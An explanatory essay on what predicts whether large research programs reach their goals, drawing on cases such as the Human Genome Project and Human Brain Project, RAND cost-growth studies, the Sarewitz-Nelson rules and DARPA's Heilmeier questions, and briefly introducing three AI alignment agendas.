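# What predicts whether ambitious research programs succeed, with ratings of three AI alignment agendas

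## What is being predicted, and how a prediction can be tested

A research program is a funded, multi-year effort by many people toward one stated technical or scientific goal. The Apollo landings and the sequencing of the human genome are the most common examples. Such efforts are popularly called "moonshots", though the Federation of American Scientists reports in *The Science of Moonshots* that several guests at a workshop on the subject called the word overused and overhyped.

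Research programs differ in how much their staff have to find out. A delivery program builds something to a specification, using principles its staff mostly understand already. In a discovery program, the staff must first learn how something works, or even what the right question is. Most programs involve some of each. Apollo leaned toward delivery, since a person had already orbited the Earth when Kennedy announced the goal. The search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease leans toward discovery.

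Before spending money, a funder wants to know which research programs will achieve their stated goals. Predicting this requires a definition of success, features that an observer can check at the start, and evidence linking those features to success.

### What counts as success

The Human Genome Project met its stated goal. The US Congress was told at the outset that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. The consortium declared it complete in April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion in the same dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement from NHGRI, the US institute that helped lead it. "Finished" meant fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, with gaps only where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA. This allowance let the consortium declare the project complete with almost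 400 gaps left.

The James Webb Space Telescope also reached its goal, but late and far over budget. Shortly before the launch in December 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the cost at $9.7 billion, nearly double the 2009 baseline, and the delay at more than seven years (*James Webb Space Telescope*, 2021). The overrun is much larger when measured from NASA's first projection, made in 1999. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) reports that NASA's 2011 estimate of $8.8 billion was already almost nine times that projection.

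The Human Brain Project, a European effort that ran from 2013 to 2023, missed its goal but produced useful work. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would reconstruct and simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project involved about 500 scientists and spent €607 million (the often-quoted €1 billion is what funders promised), but no such simulation existed when it ended. It did produce an atlas of about 200 brain structures, and a French clinical trial had enrolled 356 people to test whether personalized brain models help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

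Whether that was a failure depends on what counts as success. A panel of independent experts judged the whole decade very positively, according to the summary that EBRAINS published as *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, so it has an interest in the verdict. Still, the panel and the critics could agree on all the facts. In the passages that EBRAINS quotes, the panel assesses how far the project advanced neuroscience, while many critics had the simulated brain in mind. For the purpose of prediction, success has to mean achieving the stated goal, and by-products should be recorded separately. Otherwise nearly any well-funded program with competent staff would count as a success, and there would be little to predict.

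This definition leaves out some worthwhile efforts. The economist Mariana Mazzucato distinguishes "accelerator missions", which end in a single verifiable achievement, from "transformer missions", which have no set endpoint and succeed by changing what a system can do (Federation of American Scientists, *Algae as Analogy in an Age of Disruption and Transition Complexity*). It is hard to see how anyone could show that a transformer mission had failed.

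Whether a program met its goal is also a separate question from whether it was worth the money, and it is narrower and much easier to answer. Valdivia argued in *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) that answering the second question would take a believable picture of the world without the program, a measure of how much better off society is, and a causal link from the research to the difference. He found existing methods inadequate on all three counts and concluded that nobody can yet tell whether large bets on research produce net benefits for society.

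### Features an observer could check at the start

Six features describe the problem and the program:

- Goal definition is how precisely the people in charge can say what they will deliver, and how far they have worked out the scope and plan before committing the main money. A vague goal lets each group pursue its own version, and nobody can point to the moment when the work drifted.
- Maturity is how much of the science and technology that the program needs already works somewhere. Every missing piece is one more thing that has to go right.
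- Feedback speed is the length of the feedback cycle, the time between trying something and learning whether it worked. A team with a ten-day cycle gets some three dozen corrections a year. With a five-year cycle, the grant may run out after two.
- A success test is a criterion, agreed in advance, by which outsiders can tell whether the team met the goal. The genome project's error rate is a good example.
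- Funding durability is the chance that money continues at a usable level until the team can reach the goal.
- Leadership comes down largely to the program director, the person who chooses, steers and stops the projects within a program, and to how much authority that person has.

The list overlaps with the rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed for telling which social problems a technological fix can solve.

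Other choices concern organization, and neither option is plainly better. A funder can put everyone in one central team or distribute the work through separate grants. It can also back one route or pay for parallel approaches, meaning several different routes to the same goal, and narrow them later. In the genome project, the National Institutes of Health combined the first two options by giving five-year grants to several university centers while keeping the coordination central.

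### Why famous successes are a poor guide

Most popular accounts of these features ask what Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project had in common. Jerker Denrell, an organizational researcher, noticed the problem with this method at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell thought people need the same traits to fail spectacularly. Someone with a bad idea who gives up early or persuades nobody loses little.

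Similarly, ignoring doubters cannot explain why the genome and brain projects turned out differently, because the leaders of both did it. Many scientists were deeply skeptical of the genome project in 1990, and its leaders pressed on and succeeded. Markram also pressed on with the brain project despite widespread skepticism, and in 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting how it was going. Someone who studied only the genome project might well conclude that ignoring doubters helps a project succeed.

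Failures are hard to add to the sample because they are less well documented. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) points out that many unsuccessful projects go unpublished, which makes the real spread of outcomes in science difficult to observe.

### Kinds of evidence

A regression on many projects fits an equation that gives each feature a coefficient, which is the change in the outcome associated with one more unit of that feature when the others stay fixed. A RAND Corporation study of cost growth in pioneer industrial plants used this method. Regressions can cover dozens or thousands of projects, including failures, and they estimate the size of each association as well as its direction. They cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. For example, if hard projects are both difficult to plan and prone to overruns, and difficulty isn't measured, poor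 planning will appear to cause overruns even where it had no effect.

In a matched comparison, researchers pair funded people or projects with similar ones that were funded differently. The best-known example in science compares investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with other prize-winning scientists on ordinary government grants. Matching accounts for differences that appear on a CV, but accounts less well for whatever a selection committee saw in the interview.

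A natural experiment uses an outside event that changed conditions for some researchers but not others. Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang studied the US military's withdrawal from university research in the 1970s, when its contracts fell by nearly 70% in real terms. They measured how much each university, field and scientist depended on military money in 1970 and tracked what happened afterwards, according to the summary in the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*. The cuts came out of the politics of the Vietnam War, so they were probably not a response to the quality of any one laboratory's work. But researchers cannot choose which events occur, and cuts to hundreds of separate grants may not show what happens when one large program is cancelled.

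Single cases show in detail how a mechanism works, and one good counterexample can disprove a claim that something is always necessary, but we cannot use single cases to estimate how often something happens.

The Maryland scale, a conventional ranking of some of these designs, runs from 1 for simple correlations to 5 for randomized trials. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth keeps only evaluations that could score 3 or more (*The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale*). Its *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) places one common form of matching at 3 and a plain cross-sectional regression at 2 or below.

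Almost nothing about large programs would score a 5. The closest example is a small scheme, the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas, which gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000. A jury identifies the fundable proposals, and a partial lottery then decides which of them get money. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that about a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original objectives. This figure is useful because funders seldom ask, but a two-year seed grant is very different from a billion-euro program. More generally, the Institute for Progress's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) argues that most ideas for improving science funding lack strong evidence that they work.

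### What the numbers measure

Most of the numerical evidence concerns cost, schedule or citations, not whether a program reached its scientific goal. The Webb telescope went far over budget and schedule, but it works. Counting publications would wrongly place the Human Brain Project, which produced thousands of papers, among the great successes. Valdivia described further problems with citations in Issues in Science and Technology. A fashionable paper can collect many citations before the field discovers that the work is a dead end, and any fixed counting window penalizes work that matures slowly.

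Researchers use these measures because they are available for thousands of cases, while determining whether a program reached its goal requires a stated goal and someone willing to judge. So a finding such as "longer grants lead to more highly cited papers" is evidence about programs only if whatever raises citations also helps a team reach a fixed target. That is plausible in some cases but could fail in others, because freedom to change direction helps researchers find surprising results that get cited, but may make them less likely to finish what they promised.

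A better test would fix a rule, apply it to cases that played no part in making it, and count the hits. *Making Our Own Luck* describes how Willis and her colleagues did something like this for biomedical topics. They sorted some 18 million papers into about 50,000 topics and looked at 21 known breakthroughs in the years before they won prizes. Each had begun with a burst of new papers that quickly became influential. The group then searched 1994 to 1997 for the same pattern and found 18 instances, 17 of which led to a breakthrough. The apparent miss was a class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, which its maker withdrew over heart risks. *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) reports that 16 of the 18 have since earned a major award.

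This is impressive, with some limits. The test used past data and a small sample of 18. A high hit rate among the signals also doesn't show how many breakthroughs gave no signal. Most importantly, the method picks out topics that scientists are already flocking to. *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) gives a lead time of up to twelve years in its abstract, but the method predicts only that a field will produce something important. No comparable test seems to exist for predicting whether a particular program will deliver a particular thing.

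### A rating scale, and three agendas to rate

In the absence of a tested formula, one can still go through the features and say how an agenda stands on each. Three grades are about as fine as the evidence allows:

| Rating | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Strong | The feature is present and documented |
| Partial | The feature is present for some parts of the agenda |
| Weak | The feature is absent, or informed people dispute it |

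These ratings are judgments. No validated instrument appears to exist for scoring research programs in this way, though related tools do. The Construction Industry Institute's *Development of a Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) for Building Projects* reports that, among 33 completed building projects, those that scored below 200 out of 1,000 on an index of early planning (lower is better) were significantly more successful. The NIH also describes its breakthrough detector as validated, but that tool rates topics rather than research programs.

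Even with hindsight, informed people rate the same program differently. The Federation of American Scientists holds that when the genome project began in 1990, the available technology was not capable of the job and the first task was to develop something better. Franzoni and Stephan hold that existing techniques already guaranteed eventual success and that only the timing was in doubt. On the Human Brain Project, the Federation sees a clear goal with no clear method, while the neuroscientist David Hansel told Scientific American that the project had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain". If people can disagree this much about finished programs, ratings of unfinished ones deserve wide error bars, and the reasons behind a rating will usually be more useful than the rating itself.

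Three long-shot approaches to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are hard cases for any such scale.

Guaranteed-safe AI is an agenda to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. The agenda builds on formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated specification.

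Whole-brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal dynamics as well as its outputs. The model would be based on a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Advocates in AI safety hope that emulated people, who would have human motives, would be easier to understand and trust than minds trained from scratch.

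Agent foundations is theoretical research into what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its supporters think nobody can reliably align a very capable AI system while these concepts remain confused, so they work mainly on definitions and theorems.

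## Building something known versus finding out something unknown

A detailed plan helps people build a bridge because engineers know roughly how each part will behave. Several contractors can work at once and expect the pieces to fit. In a search for the cause of a disease, an equally detailed plan is mostly a list of guesses about results that nobody has yet. If the third experiment gives an unexpected result, the next thirty steps may be useless, and a team that has to follow them will keep working on the wrong question. Extra money is also less reliable help in discovery. The manager of a late delivery program can often hire a second crew, but doubling the staff of a discovery program may not produce the idea it needs.

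Most of the large datasets on planning and cost come from delivery programs, and a feature that predicts success there may predict very little in a discovery program. Pooling the two kinds in one study will produce an average that describes neither accurately.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson published a book asking why the United States could land a man on the moon but couldn't solve the social problems of its inner cities, a question people then called the moon and the ghetto problem. He later returned to it with Daniel Sarewitz, who studies how research benefits the public. According to The New York Times' *Knowledge Is Power Only if You Know How to Use It* (2007), they wanted a less politically charged comparison, so they chose to compare vaccinating children against measles with teaching first graders to read.

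Their answer appeared in Nature in 2008 as three rules for spotting problems that research is likely to solve. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, a summary of the essay, lists them roughly as follows:

- The technology largely embodies the cause and effect that connect the problem to the solution.
- People can judge its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
- Research improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

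Vaccination does well on all three. The vaccine contains almost everything that matters for preventing measles, so the nurse doesn't need to understand immunology and the child only has to get the shot. This is why vaccines work reliably even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system" (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). The effect is easy to check, since vaccinated children either catch measles or don't. The vaccine itself is the standard core, and researchers have been adding improvements to it for two centuries.

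How well a method of teaching reading works depends on the teacher, the child and the home, as well as on nutrition, classmates and school funding. No method has won general acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson see no compelling evidence that reading instruction has become more effective, even over a century. Many reading researchers would object that the evidence for teaching phonics systematically is stronger than that. But even a method that succeeds in trials, unlike a vaccine, has to be carried out anew by every teacher, with varying skill.

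Critics complained that the two cases aren't comparable, because a vaccine's effect is almost automatic and a reading lesson's isn't. Sarewitz replied that this difference was his point. The difference can also change over time. In the 17th century, Massachusetts considered reading so well understood that it required families to teach it at home. A century later, most of Boston's physicians rejected smallpox inoculation because it went against accepted practice.

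Standard procedures improve vaccination, but according to the lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how*, tight routines often hinder good performance in education because what works varies so much from case to case.

A program can satisfy the rules and still leave the larger problem unsolved. Covid vaccines worked, yet Francis Collins, who was retiring as head of the National Institutes of Health, said he had never imagined that 60 million Americans would still not have taken them (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology). The program to develop a vaccine succeeded, but a program to protect the whole population would also have had to get people to take it.

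Some vaccine programs are not delivery programs. In the mid-1980s the US health secretary predicted a vaccine against HIV within two years. Three decades later, Yaqub (2015), in *Variation in the dynamics and performance of industrial innovation*, found that an effective vaccine was still not in prospect, despite research spending of almost $1 billion a year. He gives two reasons. First, people who catch HIV do not clear it naturally, so vaccine designers have no natural immunity to copy, and a faulty vaccine could infect someone for life. Second, no animal reproduces the human disease well enough for researchers to learn safely from animals instead.

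Polio, yellow fever and diphtheria were once similarly difficult, and vaccines for all three came after researchers developed better techniques and animal models. Yaqub chose and sorted his cases knowing how they had turned out, so his account is more an explanation than a tested prediction. Still, it suggests that discovery work on a modest-looking tool can turn the rest of a program into delivery.

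### Turning the rules into a score

In 2016 Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz worked out how a funder might apply the rules systematically, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the funder takes their average or most common opinion. Each score p then goes through an S-shaped curve, g(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This lowers scores below one half and raises scores above it: 0.2 becomes 0.104, 0.8 becomes 0.896, and 0.5 stays where it is. The funder multiplies the three results and takes the cube root:

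F = ∛[g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]

Because the formula multiplies, a zero on any rule makes the whole score zero. Almudi and colleagues call this the veto axiom. A simple average has no veto, as two of their energy-storage examples and one invented technology show:

| Technology | Cause and effect | Standard core | Clear criteria | Simple average | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
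| Pumped hydropower | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Invented example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Pumped hydropower stores energy by pumping water uphill. Its core is well proven, but experimenting with reservoirs is expensive. In the simple average, the proven core offsets this, so pumped hydropower ties with batteries, the other real technology, whereas the formula ranks batteries higher. The invented technology has the best average of the three, but the formula rules it out.

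The choice of curve can also change which technologies get funded. For a funder desperate for a solution, Almudi and colleagues offer a curve that rises quickly at low scores, which gives batteries 0.62 and pumped hydropower 0.54. With a cutoff of 0.5, this funder backs both, while the cautious funder backs only batteries.

The decimals deserve little weight. The three economists assigned the scores themselves, using only the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and presented them as an illustration. In their historical test, they gave 0.18 to natural dyes and 0.90 to the synthetic dyes that replaced them, but they already knew which had won. The storage example was closer to a real forecast. They ranked batteries first of five options, although they wrote that batteries on the scale required were physically unfeasible. Utilities have since built very large ones, so the ranking has held up better than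 the reasoning behind it.

Almudi and colleagues also conclude that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Following them doesn't guarantee progress because chance and surprise play too large a part in invention. Their example of progress without the rules is Alessandro Volta's electric battery. Volta had no body of theory to guide him and no standard device to improve, and his first results came partly by coincidence.

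Under the veto, a funder who scored Volta's work at zero on those two rules would have turned down one of the most useful inventions in history, and the same technology tops the storage ranking two centuries later. The best way to reconcile the veto with this case is probably to treat a low score as a warning about the near term. Somebody has to create a standard core before anybody can improve it, and the rules are a poor guide to who will succeed at that. In the ASU News report, Sarewitz himself advises funders to describe programs that fail the rules as exploration that can succeed only over the long term and has a significant chance of failure.

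### Why ask a distant question at all

If such work is slow and likely to fail, a funder needs a reason to pay for it. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) gives one, based on a mathematical model of how researchers choose questions.

They place all possible questions along a line and assume that the answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random walk, so neighboring questions tend to have similar answers. A known answer helps researchers guess at nearby ones, but the guess becomes less certain with distance. Beyond the last known answer, the variance of the guess (a measure of its uncertainty) equals the distance d from that answer. In a gap of length X between two known answers, the variance at distance d from either one is only d(X − d)/X, because researchers can use the answers on both sides.

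A researcher searches a range of possible answers and succeeds if the truth lies inside it. The vaguer the initial guess, the wider the range must be to give the same chance of success. The effort required rises with the square of the range's width, so it is proportional to the variance of the guess. That variance doubles when a question is twice as far beyond the frontier, and so does the effort. Carnehl and Schneider mention Moderna's Covid vaccine as an easy case, which took a weekend to develop thanks to earlier knowledge of other proteins.

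The value of an answer depends on how many other questions it helps with. People in the model act on a guess only if its variance is below a threshold, set here to 1. The most useful next answer then lies 3 units beyond the frontier. Its value is 1.5, because every guess in the new gap is good enough to use. An answer 6 units out is worth only about 1.15 at first, because guesses in the middle of the gap are too uncertain to act on.

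But the distant answer makes the next researcher's job easier. The question in the middle of the gap now has a variance of 1.5. Without the distant answer, it would lie 3 units beyond the frontier and have a variance of 3, so reaching it would take twice as much effort for the same chance of success. Once someone answers it, the two halves of the gap are together worth 3.

Two ordinary steps of 3 units each would also produce a total value of 3, and would yield more of it along the way. Gans (2026) makes this objection in general form in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*. In a two-period version where research costs nothing, an ideal planner never jumps ahead and then goes back to fill the gap. The case for the jump depends on research being costly. When it is, researchers who care only about immediate value take steps shorter than 3 units and sometimes fail. In the model, a failure at the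 frontier ends progress for good, because everyone who comes later makes the same choice. A distant answer reduces this risk by making the next success more likely.

Carnehl and Schneider find that a moonshot, meaning an answer further from existing knowledge than is best in the short run, is worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research costs are moderate. If research is very expensive, nobody fills the gap afterwards. A moonshot that goes much too far similarly fails because its answer is too remote to help anyone.

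This result is theoretical, and the model's assumptions favor the moonshot. The funder controls the first researcher completely and at no cost, so the moonshot always succeeds, though Carnehl and Schneider report that adding the costs in simulations doesn't change the result. They cite some evidence that fits the model from Hill and Stein's work on structural biology, where research consortia made more novel discoveries than university researchers, but ones of lower immediate value. The model supports the claim that a distant answer can be worth more than its immediate uses, but a funder can't use it to estimate whether a particular program will find such an answer.

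### Telling which kind a program is

Even Apollo needed some discovery. Its engineers mostly worked on making existing kinds of rockets, capsules and guidance systems large and reliable enough. But nobody was sure the lunar surface would support a spacecraft, so NASA landed robotic probes there first.

The US War on Cancer began in 1971, when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by the national bicentennial in 1976. Part of the work was to improve known treatments, which were surgery, radiation and a few drugs. But biologists did not yet know what turns a normal cell into a cancer cell. Researchers did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in healthy cells.

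A reader can classify a program by listing everything that has to work for it to reach its goal, then checking whether anyone can point to a working version of each item, however small, slow or expensive. (Technology readiness levels are a finer scale for the same purpose.) If every item has a working version, the program is mostly delivery. If even one essential item has none, it is safer to treat the whole program as discovery until somebody supplies it, because the other parts can't compensate. By this test, the Human Genome Project was mostly delivery, since laboratories could already read DNA in 1990, though too slowly and expensively. The search for an HIV vaccine was discovery regardless of its budget.

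It also helps to ask the staff what they would do with twice the money. People on a delivery program can usually say what they would buy and how much time it would save, while people on a discovery program will name more things to try.

The answer can depend on how the goal is worded. In 2008, Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change and, according to Hill, recommended concentrating research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels have become very cheap, while air capture remains expensive and tiny in scale. Under the rules, replacing the world's energy system looks like a poor candidate, but making a cheaper solar panel looks like a good one, because it had a standard core and anyone could check the price per watt. Sorting a program therefore requires knowing exactly what its leaders have promised to deliver.

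## How well the goal and the plan are defined before work begins

The first of the six features is goal definition, which people who study large engineering projects call front-end definition. For a chemical plant, it means deciding what to make and how much, choosing a site, testing the soil, reading the local pollution rules and listing the equipment, all before the main spending starts. For a research program, it means saying what the team will deliver, what it still has to find out, and how outsiders will know whether it succeeded.

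The most detailed numbers on project definition come from chemical plants. In 1978 the RAND Corporation began a study for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know why cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Too few of those plants existed for statistical analysis, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used 44 similar plants from 34 companies in oil, chemicals, minerals and related industries. Most of the plants were the first of their kind in some respect, and the companies supplied about 400 items of information on each one.

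### How far off the estimates were

The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues measured cost growth as the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. They corrected for inflation and excluded the cost of events that no estimator could have foreseen, such as strikes, storms and new regulations.

| When the company made the estimate | Range estimators expected | Average ratio | Estimates |
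|---|---|---|---|
| During R&D | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Later rough estimate | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.62 | 18 |
| End of project definition | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.78 | 30 |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.83 | 27 |
| Engineering nearly complete | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.93 | 24 |

At every stage, the average estimate fell below the bottom of the range that estimators expected.

Before any adjustment for outside events, the average estimate fell about 27% short of the actual cost, and those events account for only about a quarter of the shortfall. Environmental rules made plants more expensive in the 1970s, but estimators had mostly allowed for them.

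### The cost equation

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features that could predict the ratio, and settled on five:

- New technology is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology nobody has yet proven in commercial use.
- Impurity problems are the trouble that impurities caused during development, which company engineers rated from 0 to 5.
- Process steps are the linked units in the plant, such as reactors and separators.
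- Inclusiveness is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and parts, and staff costs before opening.
- The definition index runs from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (undefined). It adds a score for how far the engineering has got to the average of four scores for knowledge of the site: its layout, its soil and water, its environmental requirements, and its health and safety requirements. Each score runs from 1 to 4.

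The fitted equation is:

estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297 × new technology − 0.02125 × impurity problems − 0.01137 × process steps + 0.00111 × inclusiveness − 0.0401 × definition index

If the process is still in R&D, the last coefficient is 0.0636 instead of 0.0401. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio. Two invented plants, each with six process steps, illustrate the equation. The first has a fairly complete plan for a proven process, and the second has a vague plan for a process still in R&D.

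| Term | First plant | Effect | Second plant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology (%) | 10 | −0.030 | 60 | −0.178 |
| Impurity problems | 1 | −0.021 | 4 | −0.085 |
| Process steps | 6 | −0.068 | 6 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness (%) | 67 | +0.074 | 33 | +0.037 |
| Definition index | 3 | −0.120 | 7 | −0.445 |
| Predicted ratio | | 0.96 | | 0.38 |

If each company estimates $100 million, the first plant will cost about $105 million and the second about $262 million. The definition term accounts for more than half of the gap between the two ratios. A board comparing the two proposals would see equal estimates, which favors the newer and vaguer project. For this reason, Merrow and colleagues warn against comparing the estimated costs of technologies at different stages.

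Vague plans produce cost estimates that are too low, not just imprecise, for several reasons. Items that nobody has thought of can only add to the cost. Planners who don't yet have a site tend to imagine an ideal one, which Merrow and colleagues call the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", and real sites usually cost more. Planners can also be more optimistic when no details contradict them.

Better definition makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't necessarily make the plant cheaper. Suppose the second company finishes its R&D and improves its definition index from 7 to 3, and nothing else changes. The predicted ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.71. If the plant still costs $262 million, the new estimate should be about $185 million. So the company discovers roughly half of the overrun before construction, when it can still redesign the plant or drop it.

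The equation predicts nearly half of the ratios in the sample to within 5 percentage points and all of them to within 17. But Merrow and colleagues chose the variables and measured the fit on the same plants, so it would probably be less accurate for new ones. Several estimates often come from the same plant, so there are fewer than 106 independent cases. Engineers also rated the impurity problems after the fact, and they may have remembered more trouble at plants that went badly. The directions of the effects are much more reliable than their estimated sizes, and Merrow and colleagues advise companies to refit the equation to their own projects.

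### Why a vague plan costs more when the science is unfinished

Each extra point on the definition index lowers the ratio by about 4 percentage points for a proven process and by more than 6 for one still in R&D. Moving from 3 to 7 on the index therefore lowers the ratio by 16 points for a proven process and by 25 for one still in R&D.

This is probably because the plan depends on the science. An engineer can't design the pollution controls without knowing what the plant will discharge, and nobody may know that until the process has run at full size. An unproven process also has no earlier plants that an estimator could use to fill gaps in the plan.

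The exact size of this interaction is uncertain because the equation has no separate term for being in R&D. The steeper slope may partly reflect worse estimates for unfinished processes at any level of definition. Still, none of the estimates reached full definition until R&D was over, so companies apparently could not finish the plan before the science.

### Whether the plants worked

Merrow and colleagues fitted a second equation to the output of 43 plants in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of what the designers intended:

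output = 85.8 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × known equations − 4.1 × waste problems − 17.9 if the plant mainly processes solids

New steps are process units whose technology is new to commercial use. Engineers rated waste problems from 0 to 5. The known equations measure is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that engineers took from data on earlier plants rather than calculating them from theory. These balances describe how much material and energy enters and leaves each unit, and engineers need them to size the equipment. An error near the start of the process can make all the equipment downstream the wrong size.

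For a liquids plant with one new step, 70% of its equations known and a waste rating of 2, the equation predicts 91% of the intended output. For a solids plant with four new steps, 20% of its equations known and a waste rating of 3, it predicts 23%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation, though the earlier cautions about fit apply here. In the plants' actual results, nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their intended output, while the rest averaged 66%.

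The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than the share of the plant those steps made up. This makes sense if a failure in any one unit can stop the whole line, and it supports treating a research program as discovery when even one essential part has no working version.

The output equation does not include definition. The index describes an estimate rather than a finished plant, and Merrow and colleagues do not report testing it against output. Together, the two equations suggest that planning mostly helps people foresee the cost, while knowledge of the process determines whether the plant works. Research funders usually care more about whether a project works than about foreseeing its cost.

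### Very large projects

RAND next studied 52 civilian projects that cost from $500 million to over $10 billion. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988) recommended that sponsors extend the definition phase to cultural, legal and especially political factors, and ask whether the project needs any new technology. Merrow (2003), in *Mega-field developments require special tactics, risk management*, later recalled that some of the failed projects had used up the local supply of workers and contractors, and that the sudden money had attracted politicians.

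By then Merrow had founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that rates companies' projects and sells advice on planning them. IPA has more data than RAND had, but it has a commercial interest in finding that planning helps, and outsiders can't check its records.

In 2003 Merrow reported that 14 giant oil and gas field developments had cost an average of 46% more than estimated, against about 2% for smaller developments. (These percentages compare actual with estimated cost, the reverse of RAND's ratio.) Seven of the 14 overran by more than 40%. New technology can't explain those failures, since only one of the 14 used much of it, and that one wasn't among the seven. The best predictor was IPA's index of front-end definition. Merrow traced the poor definition to incomplete teams and to deadlines that managers had set without asking how long the work would take.

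Later studies used larger samples. Merrow's *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects* reports a success rate of 22% for oil and gas projects above $1 billion and about 50% for similar projects in other industries. The unsuccessful oil and gas projects overran their budgets by 33% and their schedules by 30%, and 64% of them had serious production problems in the first two years. Merrow's *Walking To Run in Megaproject Execution*, published in JPT, reports that more than 60% of oil and gas megaprojects with the best practical definition succeeded. Projects that skimped on early work took 15% longer to carry out.

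Some of the difference between 22% and 60% may come from easy projects being easier to define. An oil company that already knows a reservoir well can write a good plan for it and would probably have had fewer surprises anyway. The good and bad groups in the 2003 sample had fields of similar average size, which makes this explanation less likely, but 14 projects are too few to rule it out.

Companies do less thorough planning than its returns seem to justify. Merrow (2011) estimates in *Industrial Megaprojects* that it costs 3 to 5% of the eventual capital cost, or $60 to $100 million on a $2 billion project. If the company cancels the project, it has to deduct that money from its earnings immediately. Managers under pressure to report good results therefore have a reason to skimp on planning, even when they know better.

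The Oxford professor Bent Flyvbjerg has collected a much broader set of projects, including Olympic Games, railways, dams and computer systems. Flyvbjerg (2014) estimates in *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* that the world spends $6 to $9 trillion a year on megaprojects. His database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects. Just under half finished on budget, and 8.5% finished on budget and on time, according to Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), an interview with his co-author. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits (Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*).

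Some projects overrun by far more than the average. *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business gives a mean overrun of 62%, but the worst 18% of computer projects overran by 447% on average. A contingency fund of 20 or 30% would cover only a small part of that.

These figures are a useful baseline for any large project, but they don't isolate the effect of defining the goal and plan well beforehand. Other researchers complain that studies in this field often don't disclose their source data and that few people have replicated them independently.

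### The Heilmeier questions

A research team can't survey the soil under a discovery, so it needs a different test of definition. The best-known one comes from DARPA, the US military agency that funds high-risk research. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions that the agency still applies to every proposed program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which ask in essence for:

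1. the aim, in words free of jargon
2. current practice and its limits
3. what is new about the approach, and why it should work
4. who would care, and what difference success would make
5. the risks
6. the cost
7. the time needed
8. the midterm and final "exams" that would show success

A team can answer all of these questions without knowing how its experiments will turn out. The first and last define the goal, and the second and third require the team to separate what already works from what it hopes to discover. *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, UC Davis' guidance for its researchers, explains the exams as a way to check progress along the way and recognize success at the end.

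The Human Genome Project would have had good answers to most of these questions. It had a plain aim, a slow but working method, and an error rate by which to judge its success. The Human Brain Project had a striking answer to the first question, but the third would have been much harder to answer because neuroscientists did not know which details of a brain a simulation has to include.

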